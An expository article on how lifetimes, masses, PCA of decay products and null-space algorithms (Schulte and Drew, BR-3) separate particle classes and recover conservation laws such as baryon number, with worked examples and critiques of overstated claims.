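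The J/ψ is a meson made of a charm quark and a charm antiquark, and it lives about 1,300 times longer than the Δ even though it also decays mainly through the strong force. The easiest strong decay would be into two charmed mesons, but the lightest such pair weighs about 3,730 MeV, more than the J/ψ, so the quark and antiquark have to annihilate instead. Because of the J/ψ's spin and symmetry, strong annihilation takes at least three gluons, and each additional gluon makes the decay less likely. The ηc has the same quarks and nearly the same mass, but its spin is 0 and two gluons are enough. Its width is 30.0 MeV according to Takahashi (2026), in *cc Mesons*, so it decays over 300 times faster than the J/ψ. Lifetime alone would place the J/ψ among the particles that decay electromagnetically. The same is true of the charged D* meson, which decays through the strong force but is only about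 6 MeV heavier than the products of its main decay.

At the other extreme, the W, the Z and the top quark decay through the weak force but decay 12 to 21 times faster than the Δ. The low-energy suppression doesn't apply to them because the W and Z are carriers of the weak force, so their decays don't need a virtual carrier, and the top quark is heavy enough to produce a real W. Takahashi (2026), in *Gauge and Higgs Bosons*, lists full widths of 2.14 GeV for the W and 2.4955 GeV for the Z (a GeV is 1,000 MeV), and the Particle Data Group gives 1.42 GeV for the top quark.

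The Higgs boson is an even better example of the problem. Physicists have indirectly inferred that its lifetime is about 2 × 10⁻²² seconds, which is within the range Abdelhaq and colleagues assign to strong decays, but Strassler attributes its decay to a separate "Higgs force".

Taking mass into account as well as lifetime helps only a little. One natural way is to divide a particle's width by its mass, since heavier particles have more energy to release. This ratio is 9.5 per cent for the Δ and 2.7 per cent for the W, so the W no longer appears to decay more strongly than the Δ. But the ω, a light meson that decays through the strong force, has a ratio of only 1.1 per cent, which is lower than the W's.

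A long lifetime is therefore much better evidence of which force causes a decay than a short one. An unstable hadron or lepton that lasts longer than about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds almost certainly decays through the weak force. (Positronium, an electron and a positron bound together like an atom, can last 10⁻¹⁰ seconds before decaying electromagnetically, but tables of particles don't normally include it.) A short lifetime suggests a strong decay only if the particle is already known to be a hadron, and even then an electromagnetic decay can be hard to distinguish from a slow strong one.

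A particle's lifetime also doesn't show which forces it feels. The charged pion and the muon both belong to the weak group, but the pion is a hadron and feels the strong force, while the muon is a lepton and does not. Abdelhaq and colleagues stress that the groups appear without labels for the type of interaction, but the names "strong" and "weak" come from the physicists.

### Mass as a boundary between baryons and mesons

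Abdelhaq and colleagues also noticed that every baryon on the plot of light hadrons is at least as heavy as the proton, and every meson is lighter. The names reflect the same idea, since "baryon" comes from the Greek for heavy and "meson" from the Greek for middle. The part about baryons is true by definition, because the proton is the lightest baryon, so only the part about mesons could have turned out to be false.

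The rule that mesons are lighter than the proton is false for two of the eighteen mesons in the paper's table. The proton's mass is 938.27 MeV, but the η′ has a mass of 957.78 MeV and the φ 1019.46 MeV. A cut at the proton's mass would still classify 34 of the 36 hadrons correctly. The physicists describe the list in this plot as stopping before 1960, and the rule would hold for a list that really did, because both mesons were discovered later.

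Abdelhaq and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion fails once they include particles discovered later, and they give this as their reason for looking for another way to separate baryons from mesons. Harshman's list puts the lightest charmed meson at 1,865 MeV and the lightest mesons with a bottom quark at 5,279 MeV, so all mesons of both kinds are heavier than any baryon in the Eightfold Way.

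A hadron lighter than the proton must be a meson, but to use this rule one must first know that the particle is a hadron. The muon, at 106 MeV, has a mass between those of the electron and the proton, and physicists at first mistook it for a meson.

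## Separating baryons from mesons by their decay products

Mass no longer separates baryons from mesons once charmed and bottom mesons are included, so Abdelhaq and colleagues used decay products instead. In their table, an entry is 1 if the column's particle is among the decay products of the row's particle, and 0 otherwise. They used PCA to reduce the table to two dimensions, where a line separates most of the baryons from most of the mesons.

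### Two versions of the table

The first version records only the direct products. The Λ has two common decays, into a proton and a negative pion or a neutron and a neutral pion. Particle Data Group (2025) also lists four rare ones, each making up less than one in a thousand Λ decays. Together they add a photon, an electron, a muon and two kinds of antineutrino. Taken literally, the rule gives the Λ's row nine 1s. The 1 for the muon counts as much as the 1 for the proton, though it comes from a single rare decay. The LHCb collaboration at CERN remeasured that decay's share as 1.46 in 10,000 in *Branching fraction measurement of the Λ → pµ−ν̄µ decay* (2026).

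The table also doesn't record which products occur together. The Λ usually decays to a proton and a negative pion or to a neutron and a neutral pion, so it has 1s for all four particles. Decays to a proton and a neutral pion or to a neutron and a negative pion would give the same four 1s, although neither pair has the Λ's charge of zero.

In the second version, the physicists followed each decay to the end of its chain. This makes a large difference for particles such as the Σ⁰, which decays to a Λ and a photon. The Σ⁰ shares no direct decay products with the Δ⁺⁺, which decays to a proton and a positive pion. Once the Λ's own decays are included, both baryons' rows have a 1 for the proton.

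Following the decay chain also makes rare decays less important. Among the Λ's decay products, the neutron decays to produce an electron and an antineutrino, the charged pion produces a muon, and the neutral pion produces photons. The Λ's row is therefore the same whether or not the four rare decays count.

### How PCA works

A table with a column for every particle has too many dimensions to plot. PCA replaces the columns with a few weighted sums of them that preserve as much of the variation between rows as possible.

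Suppose there are *N* particles, and *x*ᵢⱼ is the entry for particle *i* and product *j*. The first step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean, *m*ⱼ:

*x*′ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ

The usual second step is to divide each column by its standard deviation, which completes the standardisation described earlier for mass and lifetime. In a table of 0s and 1s, this inflates rare products. If a product appears in one row out of 100, standardising turns that 1 into 9.9, whereas a 1 in a column where half the entries are 1 becomes about 1.0.

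Abdelhaq and colleagues normalised the rows instead. A common way to do this is to divide each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) before centring the columns. This division turns each 1 in a row with *k* products into 1/√*k*, so a particle with many products doesn't outweigh one with few.

The third step is to calculate the covariance of every pair of columns:

*C*ⱼₖ = Σᵢ *x*′ᵢⱼ *x*′ᵢₖ / (*N* − 1)

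This is positive if products *j* and *k* tend to appear in the same rows, and negative if one tends to appear where the other doesn't. The covariances form a square matrix *C*, and the fourth step is to find its eigenvectors, the directions *v* that satisfy

*C* *v* = λ *v*

The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest λ. It points in the direction in which the particles spread out most, and its λ is the variance along that direction. The second component has the next largest λ and is at right angles to the first, and so on. A component's share of the total variance is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs.

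The last step is to project each particle onto the components. Its score on a component is

*t*ᵢ = Σⱼ *x*′ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

and its scores on two components are its coordinates on the map. PCA has no notion of a class of particles. It finds whatever varies most, and that may or may not be the difference a physicist cares about.

### A worked example

The example below shows how this works on decay chains, using only four particles and five columns. It does not distinguish particles from antiparticles or separate pions by charge.

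| Particle | Proton | Neutron | Pion | Muon | Neutrino | Score on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Δ⁺⁺ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| K⁺ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.55 |
| ρ⁺ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.55 |

All four chains contain a pion, a muon and a neutrino, so centring turns those three columns into zeros. Only the proton and neutron columns vary. Their variances are 1/3 and 1/4, and their covariance is 1/6. The eigenvalues are 0.463 and 0.120, so the first component carries 79 per cent of the variance. It weights the proton column by 0.79 and the neutron column by 0.62. The Λ's centred entries are 0.5 and 0.75, and its score is

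0.79 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.75 ≈ 0.86

Both baryons have positive scores and both mesons have negative ones, although the calculation doesn't refer to baryons. But the four particles don't form two tight groups. In the original table, the Δ⁺⁺ differs in one entry from the other baryon, the Λ, and in one entry from a meson, the K⁺.

The choice of scaling affects this.

| Scaling | Λ | Δ⁺⁺ | K⁺ and ρ⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
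| Centring only | 0.86 | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| Standardised columns | 1.67 | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| Rows divided by their length | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.27 |

The first component accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in all three cases. With standardised columns, the Δ⁺⁺ is closer to the mesons than to the Λ, because standardising gives more weight to the neutron column, which has only one 1. With normalised rows, the Δ⁺⁺ is almost twice as close to the Λ as to the mesons. Row normalisation was therefore a sensible choice, at least on this small scale.

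Using only direct decay products gives a very different result. The Λ's row is still 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 if its rare decays count, and the K⁺'s row doesn't change either, because it can decay directly to a muon and a neutrino. The Δ⁺⁺ now has only a proton and a pion, and the ρ⁺ has only pions. With centring only, the scores are 1.04 for the Λ, 0.43 for the K⁺, −0.65 for the Δ⁺⁺ and −0.82 for the ρ⁺. The first component therefore has a baryon and a meson on each side, with the Λ and K⁺ positive and the Δ⁺⁺ and ρ⁺ negative. It separates weak decays, which can produce leptons, from strong ones, which can't.

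Leaving out the Λ's decays to leptons, which make up about one in a thousand of its decays, changes the scores to 0.82 for the Λ, 0.45 for the Δ⁺⁺, −0.12 for the ρ⁺ and −1.16 for the K⁺. This separates the baryons from the mesons again. In a table of direct products, whether very rare decays are included can therefore determine what the main axis represents.

### The maps

Abdelhaq and colleagues found no distinct clusters on their map of direct decay products, but a straight line separates most of the baryons from the mesons. The proton and the neutron fall on the mesons' side.

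Both exceptions make sense. The proton doesn't decay, so by the table's rule its row is blank. In the worked example of decay chains, a blank row would score −0.55, the same as the mesons. The neutron does decay, but Particle Data Group (2024) lists essentially one decay mode, into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, sometimes with a photon. Unlike most light baryons, the neutron produces no pion, and the leptons in its row are typical products of the lighter mesons.

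The line is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper's Eightfold Way table has 36 hadrons, and there are about 69 billion ways to label 36 points on a plane "baryon" or "meson". A straight line can perfectly separate the labels in only 1,262 of them. Even with two points allowed on the wrong side, a line could separate random labels at most about once in 80,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because members of an isospin family have similar decays and aren't independent points, but decay products clearly carry information about baryon number.

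It is less clear that the program found the division. If there is no gap between two groups, an uncoloured map gives no reason to draw the line in any particular place. The physicists coloured the points by baryon number, and the colours show where the line should go. PCA is unsupervised, but reading its output this way uses labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

The map of full decay chains is better evidence. When Abdelhaq and colleagues reapplied PCA to the light baryons and mesons using these chains, the first two components separated the groups more cleanly. Full chains can't fill in the proton's row, because the proton has no decay chain, unless it counts as its own end product. But they help with baryons whose direct products include other unstable baryons, such as the Σ⁰. The chains also come from measured decays, so using them introduced no theory of what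 hadrons are made of. It was still a choice between two ways of recording the same data, and the better one was the one whose map agreed with the known answer.

The third map covers all the particles that the Particle Data Group lists. Baryons, mesons and antibaryons lie along separate straight lines, and the physicists enlarged a dense cluster of points in a second panel. Someone had to choose which components to show, and this map uses the second and third instead of the first and second. The first component has the most variance by definition, so the largest difference between the particles' decay lists was apparently something other than baryon number. It may plausibly have been the length of the lists, since heavy particles have many more ways to decay than light ones and row normalisation only partly compensates.

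### Why the split exists

Because baryon number is conserved and the proton is the lightest baryon, every baryon's decay chain ends in a proton. A meson can produce a proton only together with an antibaryon, and the lightest such pair, a proton and an antiproton, has a mass of 1,877 MeV. All 18 mesons in the Eightfold Way table are far lighter than that, and the lightest charmed meson is about 12 MeV too light.

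For light hadrons, you could separate baryons from mesons using only the proton column of the chain table, and you would misclassify only the proton itself. With PCA, nobody has to specify in advance which column matters, but this is a modest advantage when the answer is so easy to see in the data.

In the July slides, Abdelhaq and colleagues attributed the split to the particles at the end of the chain, with protons and neutrons for baryons "vs. leptons (for mesons)". The proton and neutron part is right, but the lepton part needs qualifying because most baryon chains contain leptons too. A Λ, for example, produces a pion, which produces a muon and a neutrino. In the worked example, the lepton columns cancel out and contribute only through row normalisation, which gives each 1 in the K⁺'s shorter row a value of 0.58, compared with 0.45 in the Λ's.

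Antiprotons have their own column in a table that treats antiparticles separately, so antibaryons can form a third group. The two columns should look like this if even very rare decays count:

| Particle | Baryon number | Proton in chain | Antiproton in chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-Λ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| K⁺ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B⁺ (a bottom meson) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Λb (a bottom baryon) | +1 | 1 | 1 |

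Subtracting the antiproton column from the proton column gives the correct baryon number for the first four particles. The B⁺ is heavy enough to produce a proton and an antiproton together, and the Particle Data Group's *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries* (2026) includes measurements of its decay to such a pair and a kaon. Aaij (2026) and the rest of the LHCb collaboration also observed, for the first time, a bottom-strange meson decaying to a charmed baryon and its antibaryon. About five in 100,000 of these mesons decay this way.

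The Λb is an exception to this rule because it can decay to a Λ and a J/ψ, and the J/ψ occasionally decays to a proton and an antiproton. Its decay chains can therefore produce two protons and one antiproton, but a table of 0s and 1s records only whether each is present, not how many there are. A bottom baryon then has the same entries in these two columns as a bottom meson. A map of all known particles could still separate them if other columns differ or if the table omits such rare decays, but the simple explanation in terms of protons is not enough for heavy hadrons.

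### From a map to a conservation law

The physicists wrote in their conclusions that this method "allowed us to identify the baryon number as an emergent feature". The wording is fair if the emphasis is on "us", since PCA gave each particle a coordinate and the physicists recognised what it was related to. NYU Abu Dhabi described this as an AI rediscovering a fundamental symmetry, which is a much stronger claim.

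Baryon number is conserved when a Λ decays to a proton and a pion, because the Λ and the proton each have baryon number 1 and the pion has 0. The scores from the worked example are not conserved in this decay, since the Λ scores 0.86 while the proton and the pion would each score −0.55, for a total of −1.10. The proton would score this low because its row is blank, and the pion because its decay chain contains no proton or neutron. The scores also differ between the Λ and the Δ⁺⁺, though both have the same baryon number.

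The study did not use the line to derive a conserved number, though other programs have computed such numbers directly from lists of reactions. One could give every particle on one side of the line the value 1 and every particle on the other side 0, then check whether the total stays the same in known reactions. The check would be necessary because the map doesn't show which side should get the 1. If mesons had the value 1 and baryons 0, the total would change from 0 to 1 when a Λ decays. The proton would also have to be moved to the baryon side first, at least on the map of direct products.

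The table also leaves out unsuccessful searches. For the Λ, the Particle Data Group lists eleven, all for decays that would violate baryon number conservation, such as decay into a kaon and an electron. The upper limits on these decays range from 0.4 to 74 per million Λ decays.

### The same idea with atoms

The study cites *Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attempt to rediscover the periodic table from the chemical formulas of known compounds. The program had no information about atomic weight, electrons or chemical properties.

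They took compounds of two to four elements from a database of about 60,000 inorganic compounds and split each formula into an atom and its "environment", meaning the rest of the formula. Bismuth selenide, Bi₂Se₃, gives two such pairs. For bismuth, the environment is "two of this atom, with three selenium atoms", and for selenium, "three of this atom, with two bismuth atoms". The resulting table had 85 rows for atoms and 54,032 columns for environments, and each entry was the number of times that pair occurred.

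Zhou and colleagues divided each row by its length, as in the row normalisation described above. They then applied singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA and gives the same components if the columns are centred first. This reduced each atom to a list of 20 numbers. *Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (2021) compares the idea to knowing a word by the company it keeps.

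The reduction can connect atoms that have no environment in common. In a small example with seven compounds, sulphur appears only with bismuth and oxygen only with antimony, so their rows don't overlap. But bismuth and antimony combine with similar partners, which makes the two environments similar and brings sulphur and oxygen together. In the table of direct decay products, the rows for the Σ⁰ and the Δ⁺⁺ don't overlap either. Abdelhaq and colleagues solved this problem by following the decay chains, which replaces the Λ with the particles it decays into.

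A clustering program then grouped the 34 main-group elements by their lists of numbers. The alkali metals, the alkaline earth metals, the halogens and the oxygen family each formed a separate group. Zhou and colleagues report that the boron, carbon and nitrogen families merged into one large cluster, that thallium was close to the alkali metals, and that lead was close to the alkaline earth metals. They therefore overstate the result when they describe the groups as "exactly the same as those in the periodic table". The program also recovered the table's columns but not its rows, so it didn't find the periodic repetition.

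People influenced this table too, because chemists often look for new compounds by replacing an element with another from the same group. A list of known compounds therefore partly reflects the periodic table they were using. Still, the environments preserve more information than the decay table, because each column represents a whole combination. The equivalent for particles would be a single column for "proton and negative pion" instead of a separate column for each particle.

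Keeping combinations of decay products together doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Hypergraph-based decay analysis for predicting and classifying states beyond regge trajectories*, Gao (2026) represented decays as hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join a particle to all the products of a decay. Features of these networks added no significant explanatory power when Gao tried to explain why some of 20 Δ resonances depart from the expected relation between spin and mass. The sample is small, and explaining these departures is harder than telling whether a particle is a baryon, so the result is weak evidence about how well a table that keeps combinations together would separate baryons from mesons.

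The biggest difference from the particle study is that Zhou and colleagues then used their lists of numbers to train a small neural network to predict the formation energies of crystals made of four elements. They used 5,645 compounds and set aside a tenth for testing. The average error was as low as 0.15 electronvolts per atom, better than when the network used each element's position in the periodic table. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers padded the periodic-table positions with random numbers to make the two inputs equally long. Even so, it tested whether the components contained useful chemistry without relying on someone to recognise a pattern in a picture. Abdelhaq and colleagues report no comparable test of their decay components, such as hiding some of the known products and trying to predict them from the rest.

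## Programs that derive conservation laws from reactions

When a Λ decays, the baryon numbers of its products add up to its own, but their positions on the study's decay map do not add up to its position. Programs that compute numbers with this additive property from lists of reactions, instead of descriptions of particles, have existed since at least 1991. In *Algorithmic Derivation of Additive Selection Rules and Particle Families from Reaction Data*, Schulte and Drew (2006) gave a program 205 known reactions among 193 particles. It returned baryon number, electric charge and three numbers that count different types of lepton.

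### Conservation as a set of equations

The method numbers the kinds of particle from 1 to *n* and represents each reaction as a vector, which is a list of *n* integers. Each entry is the number of particles of the corresponding kind that go into the reaction minus the number that come out. When two protons collide and produce two protons and a neutral pion, the proton's entry is 0 and the pion's is −1.

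A quantity such as electric charge is also a list of *n* numbers, one value for each particle. A reaction *r* conserves the quantity *q* if the total is the same before and after, which means that

*q* · *r* = *q*₁*r*₁ + *q*₂*r*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*r*ₙ = 0

Each observed reaction provides one equation of this kind. The lists *q* that satisfy all the equations make up the null space of the table of reactions, which is routine to compute with linear algebra. If *k* of the reactions are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, there are *n* − *k* independent conserved quantities.

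Four reactions among seven particles are enough to show how this works. In the table, ν̄ is the electron antineutrino and γ is the photon.

| Reaction | n | p | e⁻ | ν̄ | π⁻ | π⁰ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n → p + e⁻ + ν̄ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π⁻ → e⁻ + ν̄ | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| π⁰ → γ + γ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| p + p → p + p + π⁰ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

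If each symbol stands for that particle's value of the unknown quantity, the rows become four equations:

n = p + e⁻ + ν̄
π⁻ = e⁻ + ν̄
π⁰ = 2γ
π⁰ = 0

The last two equations require the neutral pion and the photon to have the value 0. The values of the proton, the electron and the antineutrino can be chosen freely, and they determine the values of the neutron and the negative pion. Seven unknowns and four independent equations leave three independent quantities. Physicists would choose the first three rows below, but the last two rows also satisfy the equations.

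| Quantity | n | p | e⁻ | ν̄ | π⁻ | π⁰ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Baryon number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Electron number | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baryon number minus charge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The row above minus electron number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These quantities also apply to reactions that weren't in the input. Subtracting the second reaction from the first gives n → p + π⁻, which conserves all three. A neutron is much too light to decay this way, but the method can't detect that because it has no information about energy. The reverse process does occur when a proton captures a slow negative pion and a photon carries away the energy. The reaction n + n → p + p + e⁻ + e⁻ conserves charge and baryon number but raises electron number from 0 to 2, so the laws forbid it.

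PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. A conserved quantity is a direction along which the reaction vectors don't vary at all, because each has a dot product of 0 with it. If someone ran PCA on a table of reactions without centring the columns, the conservation laws would be the components with an eigenvalue of zero, which people normally discard.

### What the program found with 193 particles

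Schulte and Drew's program had no data on the particles' masses, charges, spins or lifetimes. It represented each particle only as a number from 1 to 193. Antiparticles had their own numbers, and nothing linked them to the corresponding particles. The reactions came from the Particle Data Group's 2006 review and from textbooks. They included one decay, usually the most common, for each of the 182 particles that decay. Schulte (2008), in *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, counts 199 decays among the 205 reactions.

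The null space had five dimensions. Schulte and Drew found that electric charge, baryon number, electron number, muon number and tau number span it, so any other quantity that all 205 reactions conserve is a combination of these five. Electron number is +1 for the electron and its neutrino, −1 for their antiparticles and 0 for everything else. Muon number and tau number are defined the same way for the muon, the tau and their neutrinos.

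Schulte and Drew prove that the number of independent conserved quantities can't exceed the number of particles that don't decay, which makes the total of five less surprising. A particle always decays into lighter ones, so once the stable particles have values, the decays determine the rest, starting with the lightest unstable particle. The limit here is eleven, because eleven particles in the list have no decay: the photon, the proton, the electron, the three neutrinos, and the antiparticles of all but the photon.

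If antiparticles must have opposite values, each particle-antiparticle pair has only one free value. Schulte and Drew then put the limit at six quantities, counting the photon as a pair with itself. But the photon's value must equal its own negative, so it can only be 0, and the limit is five. The five standard quantities give antiparticles opposite values and are conserved in every reaction on the list, so one could have known without running the program that no sixth quantity of this type was possible.

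The small example illustrates the bound. Four of its seven particles have no listed decay, so the three decays alone leave four conserved quantities. One of them counts photons, with 1 for a photon and 2 for a neutral pion. The collision that produces a neutral pion from kinetic energy does not conserve this quantity, so three remain.

### Infinitely many equivalent laws

The null space contains all the possible laws and doesn't single out baryon number. Schulte, for example, replaces baryon number with the sum of baryon number and muon number. The new set of five laws allows and forbids exactly the same reactions as the old one, but none of its laws corresponds to the baryons. Since laws can be combined in any proportion, infinitely many sets allow and forbid the same reactions, and no further reaction could distinguish between them.

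Even the number of laws depends on what one asks for. Valdes-Perez and Erdmann (1994), in *Systematic Induction and Parsimony of Phenomenological Conservation Laws*, proved that if conservation laws can account for a set of observed and unobserved reactions at all, a single law is enough, unless there are additional constraints. To see why, take the quantity

charge + 10 × baryon number + 100 × electron number

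As long as no reaction on the list changes any of the three by ten or more, a change in one can't cancel a change in another, so the combined number is conserved only when all three are. Judged only by its fit to the data, this is a good law, but physicists would not want it.

Schulte and Drew solved this by requiring the laws to sort particles into families. They define a family set as a group of quantities where each particle has a nonzero value for at most one. Baryon, electron, muon and tau number form such a set. Of the four, a proton has only baryon number and a muon only muon number. Electric charge doesn't fit because protons, electrons and muons all have it, so Schulte and Drew take charge as known in advance. They then prove that any family set divides the particles into the same four families as the standard set if the two make the same predictions when each is combined with charge.

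Without charge, the core of the proof is short. Suppose two family sets span the same null space. Any quantity in the new set is a combination of old ones, and because the old families don't overlap, nothing can cancel, so the new family must contain at least one old family in full. That old quantity is also a combination of new ones. Any other new quantity in the combination would give nonzero values to particles outside the new family, where the old quantity is zero, so the two quantities are the same apart from a constant factor. Adding charge makes the proof longer and requires at least three families.

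Trying the alternatives confirms that the seven-particle example again has only one solution. Baryon number covers the neutron and the proton, and electron number covers the electron and the antineutrino. Every other pair of independent quantities overlaps on at least one particle.

To find the families, the program looked for quantities that completed the set with charge and had the smallest possible sum of absolute values. This produced the standard four, though some signs might be reversed. The sign is a convention, so calling protons −1 and antiprotons +1 would change nothing.

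For baryon number, this is a much stronger result than a line on a map. The program gives each particle a whole number that can be checked against any reaction, and it didn't need anyone to colour the points. Researchers still contributed two ideas, that the laws should be sums and that particles should belong to separate families. Schulte defends the second by arguing that laws of nature should reflect real distinctions between things. He also points out that such a division need not exist, though it is unique if it does.

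### Theory in the reaction list

The results for leptons depend more on theory than the result for baryons does. Experimenters almost never see the neutrino in a decay. They infer it from missing energy and momentum, and usually identify its kind from the charged lepton that came with it. Labeling the products of muon decay as an electron, a muon neutrino and an electron antineutrino therefore already assumes that electron number and muon number balance. In 1962, Columbia University physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory found independent evidence that electron and muon neutrinos are distinct when neutrinos from pion decay produced muons but no electrons, although someone still had to apply that finding to each entry in the table.

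Finding baryon number doesn't require these labels. Deleting the antineutrino column from the small example leaves six particles and four independent equations, so there are two conserved quantities, charge and baryon number.

Leaving out rare events also affects which lepton numbers appear to be conserved. Neutrinos can change from one kind to another as they travel, a process called neutrino oscillation. When a muon neutrino becomes a tau neutrino, muon number and tau number both change, and only their sum is conserved. If the data included oscillations between all three kinds, the five conserved quantities would be reduced to three: charge, baryon number and total lepton number. Schulte and Drew acknowledge that their list of frequent decays excludes oscillations, and see no obstacle in principle to including them.

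Schulte (2001) proved in *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics* that with *n* particles, such conflicts force the method to revise its laws at most *n* times, provided that some set of conservation laws is correct and every particle is detectable. Each reaction that forces a revision isn't a combination of earlier ones, so it removes at least one dimension from the null space, which starts with only *n*.

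### BR-3 and the problem of strangeness

The earliest of these programs, BR-3, worked more by guessing, as a physicist might. Kocabas (1991) described it in *Conflict Resolution as Discovery in Particle Physics*. BR-3 started with the electric charges of 36 particles. In its main test, Kocabas gave it fourteen observed reactions and four that conserve charge but never happen, and the program had to explain why those four don't occur.

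One decay that BR-3 had to rule out was that of a proton into a positron and a photon. It postulated a new quantity and tried values of −1, 0 and 1 that would make this decay unbalanced. It first gave the photon a value of 1 and the proton and positron 0. This failed because a neutral pion decays into two photons and would have needed a value of 2. It next tried −1 for the positron and 0 for the proton and photon. To keep the decays of the neutron and the muon balanced, it then gave the electron, muon and neutrino a value of 1, which made the new quantity lepton number.

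Lepton number doesn't explain why a proton never decays into two pions, so BR-3 postulated a second quantity. After several failed attempts, it assigned 1 to the proton, the neutron and the Λ, and 0 to the pions and the neutral kaon. This quantity, baryon number, also explained why the other two reactions were absent. The program could equally well have assigned the 1 to the kaon instead of the Λ, because the two appeared only as products of the same collision. Kocabas ruled this out by adding decays of the kaon into pions.

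Given a different set of reactions, BR-3 also found electron number and muon number. It didn't find tau number, because electron and muon number were enough to explain all the unobserved reactions on the list.

BR-3 needed a list of reactions that don't happen. Schulte and Drew replaced that list with a rule that physicists attribute to Gell-Mann: "anything which is not prohibited is compulsory". If every allowed reaction eventually occurs, the best laws are the ones that forbid as many unobserved reactions as possible, and finding them means keeping every independent quantity in the null space. The rule makes the calculation simple, but it also means that a reaction nobody has looked for counts the same as one that a thorough search failed to find.

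In *Algebraic Reasoning About Reactions*, Valdés-Pérez (1994) replaced BR-3's trial and error with algebra. According to Yokota and Hearne (2023), in *Mining for Conserved Constituents and Quantities*, he used the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions. Yokota and Hearne returned to searching. They took BR-3's fourteen observed reactions, labelled the neutrinos by type, and let each of the fourteen particles take an integer value from −2 to 2, which gives about 6.1 billion combinations. Their first run checked 41,021 of them in just over two and a half hours and found no exact solution.

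The null space of those fourteen reactions takes a few minutes to work out by hand. In four of the reactions, the same particles come out as went in, so their equations reduce to 0 = 0. A fifth equation follows from the others. That leaves nine independent equations for fourteen particles, and therefore five conserved quantities: charge, baryon number, electron number, muon number and strangeness.

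Strangeness appears among the conserved quantities only because the list omits weak decays of strange particles. The only listed reaction with strange particles is the collision of a negative pion and a proton that produces a Λ and a neutral kaon. If the list also included the ordinary decay of the Λ into a proton and a negative pion, conservation would require a strangeness of −1 to equal 0, so strangeness would no longer be conserved in every reaction. Schulte and Drew's program didn't find strangeness because their list included weak decays, which don't conserve it.

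Another reason BR-3 had trouble with strangeness was that it tried too narrow a range of values. When Kocabas tested it on reactions from a textbook, it tried every combination of −1, 0 and 1, found none that worked and stopped. Real strangeness values run from −3 to 3. Valdes-Perez and Erdmann applied their own procedure to historical data on the discovery of strangeness and reported "interesting results".

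To recover strangeness, one has to sort the reactions by the force that causes them before computing the null space. Lifetimes would be a natural way to do this, since the plot in "Rediscovering the Standard Model with AI" cleanly separates hadrons that decay through the weak force from the others. If one kept only decays of the short-lived hadrons and added some collisions, strangeness would be among the conserved quantities. Abdelhaq and colleagues didn't take this step, although their abstract lists strangeness and charm among the conserved quantities they identified.

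### Hidden particles

Some rules about reactions can't be written as conserved sums of the particles on the list. Schulte (2009), in *Simultaneous Discovery of Conservation Laws and Hidden Particles With Smith Matrix Decomposition*, uses a made-up example with two reactions:

K → μ
K + K → K + K + μ + μ

The letters are only labels here. The first reaction requires K and μ to have equal values, and the second requires the value of μ to be 0, so both must be 0. This means that no nonzero quantity is conserved and no reaction is forbidden, including K + K → μ. But K + K → μ changes the total number of particles by one, while both observed reactions change it by an even number.

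A hidden particle can turn this pattern into a conservation law. If the second reaction also produced an unseen particle *h*, then assigning K = 1, μ = 1 and *h* = −2 would give a conserved quantity. The reaction K + K → μ starts with a total of 2 and ends with 1, and no number of hidden particles with a value of −2 can make up the difference.

Schulte proved that hidden particles allow stricter laws exactly when the table's Smith normal form has an entry other than 0 or 1. The Smith normal form is the diagonal table produced by applying certain reversible steps to a table of whole numbers. An entry of 2 means that some reaction isn't a whole-number combination of the observed ones, but twice that reaction is. For the 205 particle reactions, the calculation took about three minutes on the computers of the time.

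With all the neutrinos and antineutrinos included, every entry was 0 or 1, so no further particles were needed. When Schulte removed the electron antineutrino, a 2 appeared. He concluded that the program indicates the need for this particle, in agreement with the Standard Model.

This bears on an open question in physics, which is whether the neutrino and the antineutrino are really different particles. The usual test is the process from the small example, in which two neutrons become two protons and two electrons with no antineutrinos. It can occur only if electron number is not conserved. Schulte's program proposed a new test:

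Υ + Λ → p + e⁻

The Υ (upsilon) is a meson made of a bottom quark and its antiquark. By Schulte's reasoning, this reaction should be absent if and only if a separate electron antineutrino exists.

The proposal doesn't work, because angular momentum forbids the reaction in either case. The Υ has spin 1 and the Λ has spin 1/2, so their total spin is a half-integer. The proton and the electron each have spin 1/2, so their total spin is a whole number, and motion can only add or subtract whole numbers. The program couldn't check this because it had no information about spin. The 2 in the Smith normal form probably reflects the same rule, that particles with half-integer spin appear and disappear in even numbers. That rule holds whether or not the antineutrino is a separate particle, so the 2 is weak evidence for a separate antineutrino.

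### From hidden particles to quarks

Quarks are also hidden objects, and several programs have looked for them. Kocabas mentions REVOLVER, a 1988 program by Donald Rose and Pat Langley that inferred the quark content of some particles from reactions and the known quark content of other particles. Kocabas and Langley describe BR-4, a successor to BR-3 that can also postulate new particles, in *Integration of Research Tasks in Modeling Discoveries in Particle Physics*.

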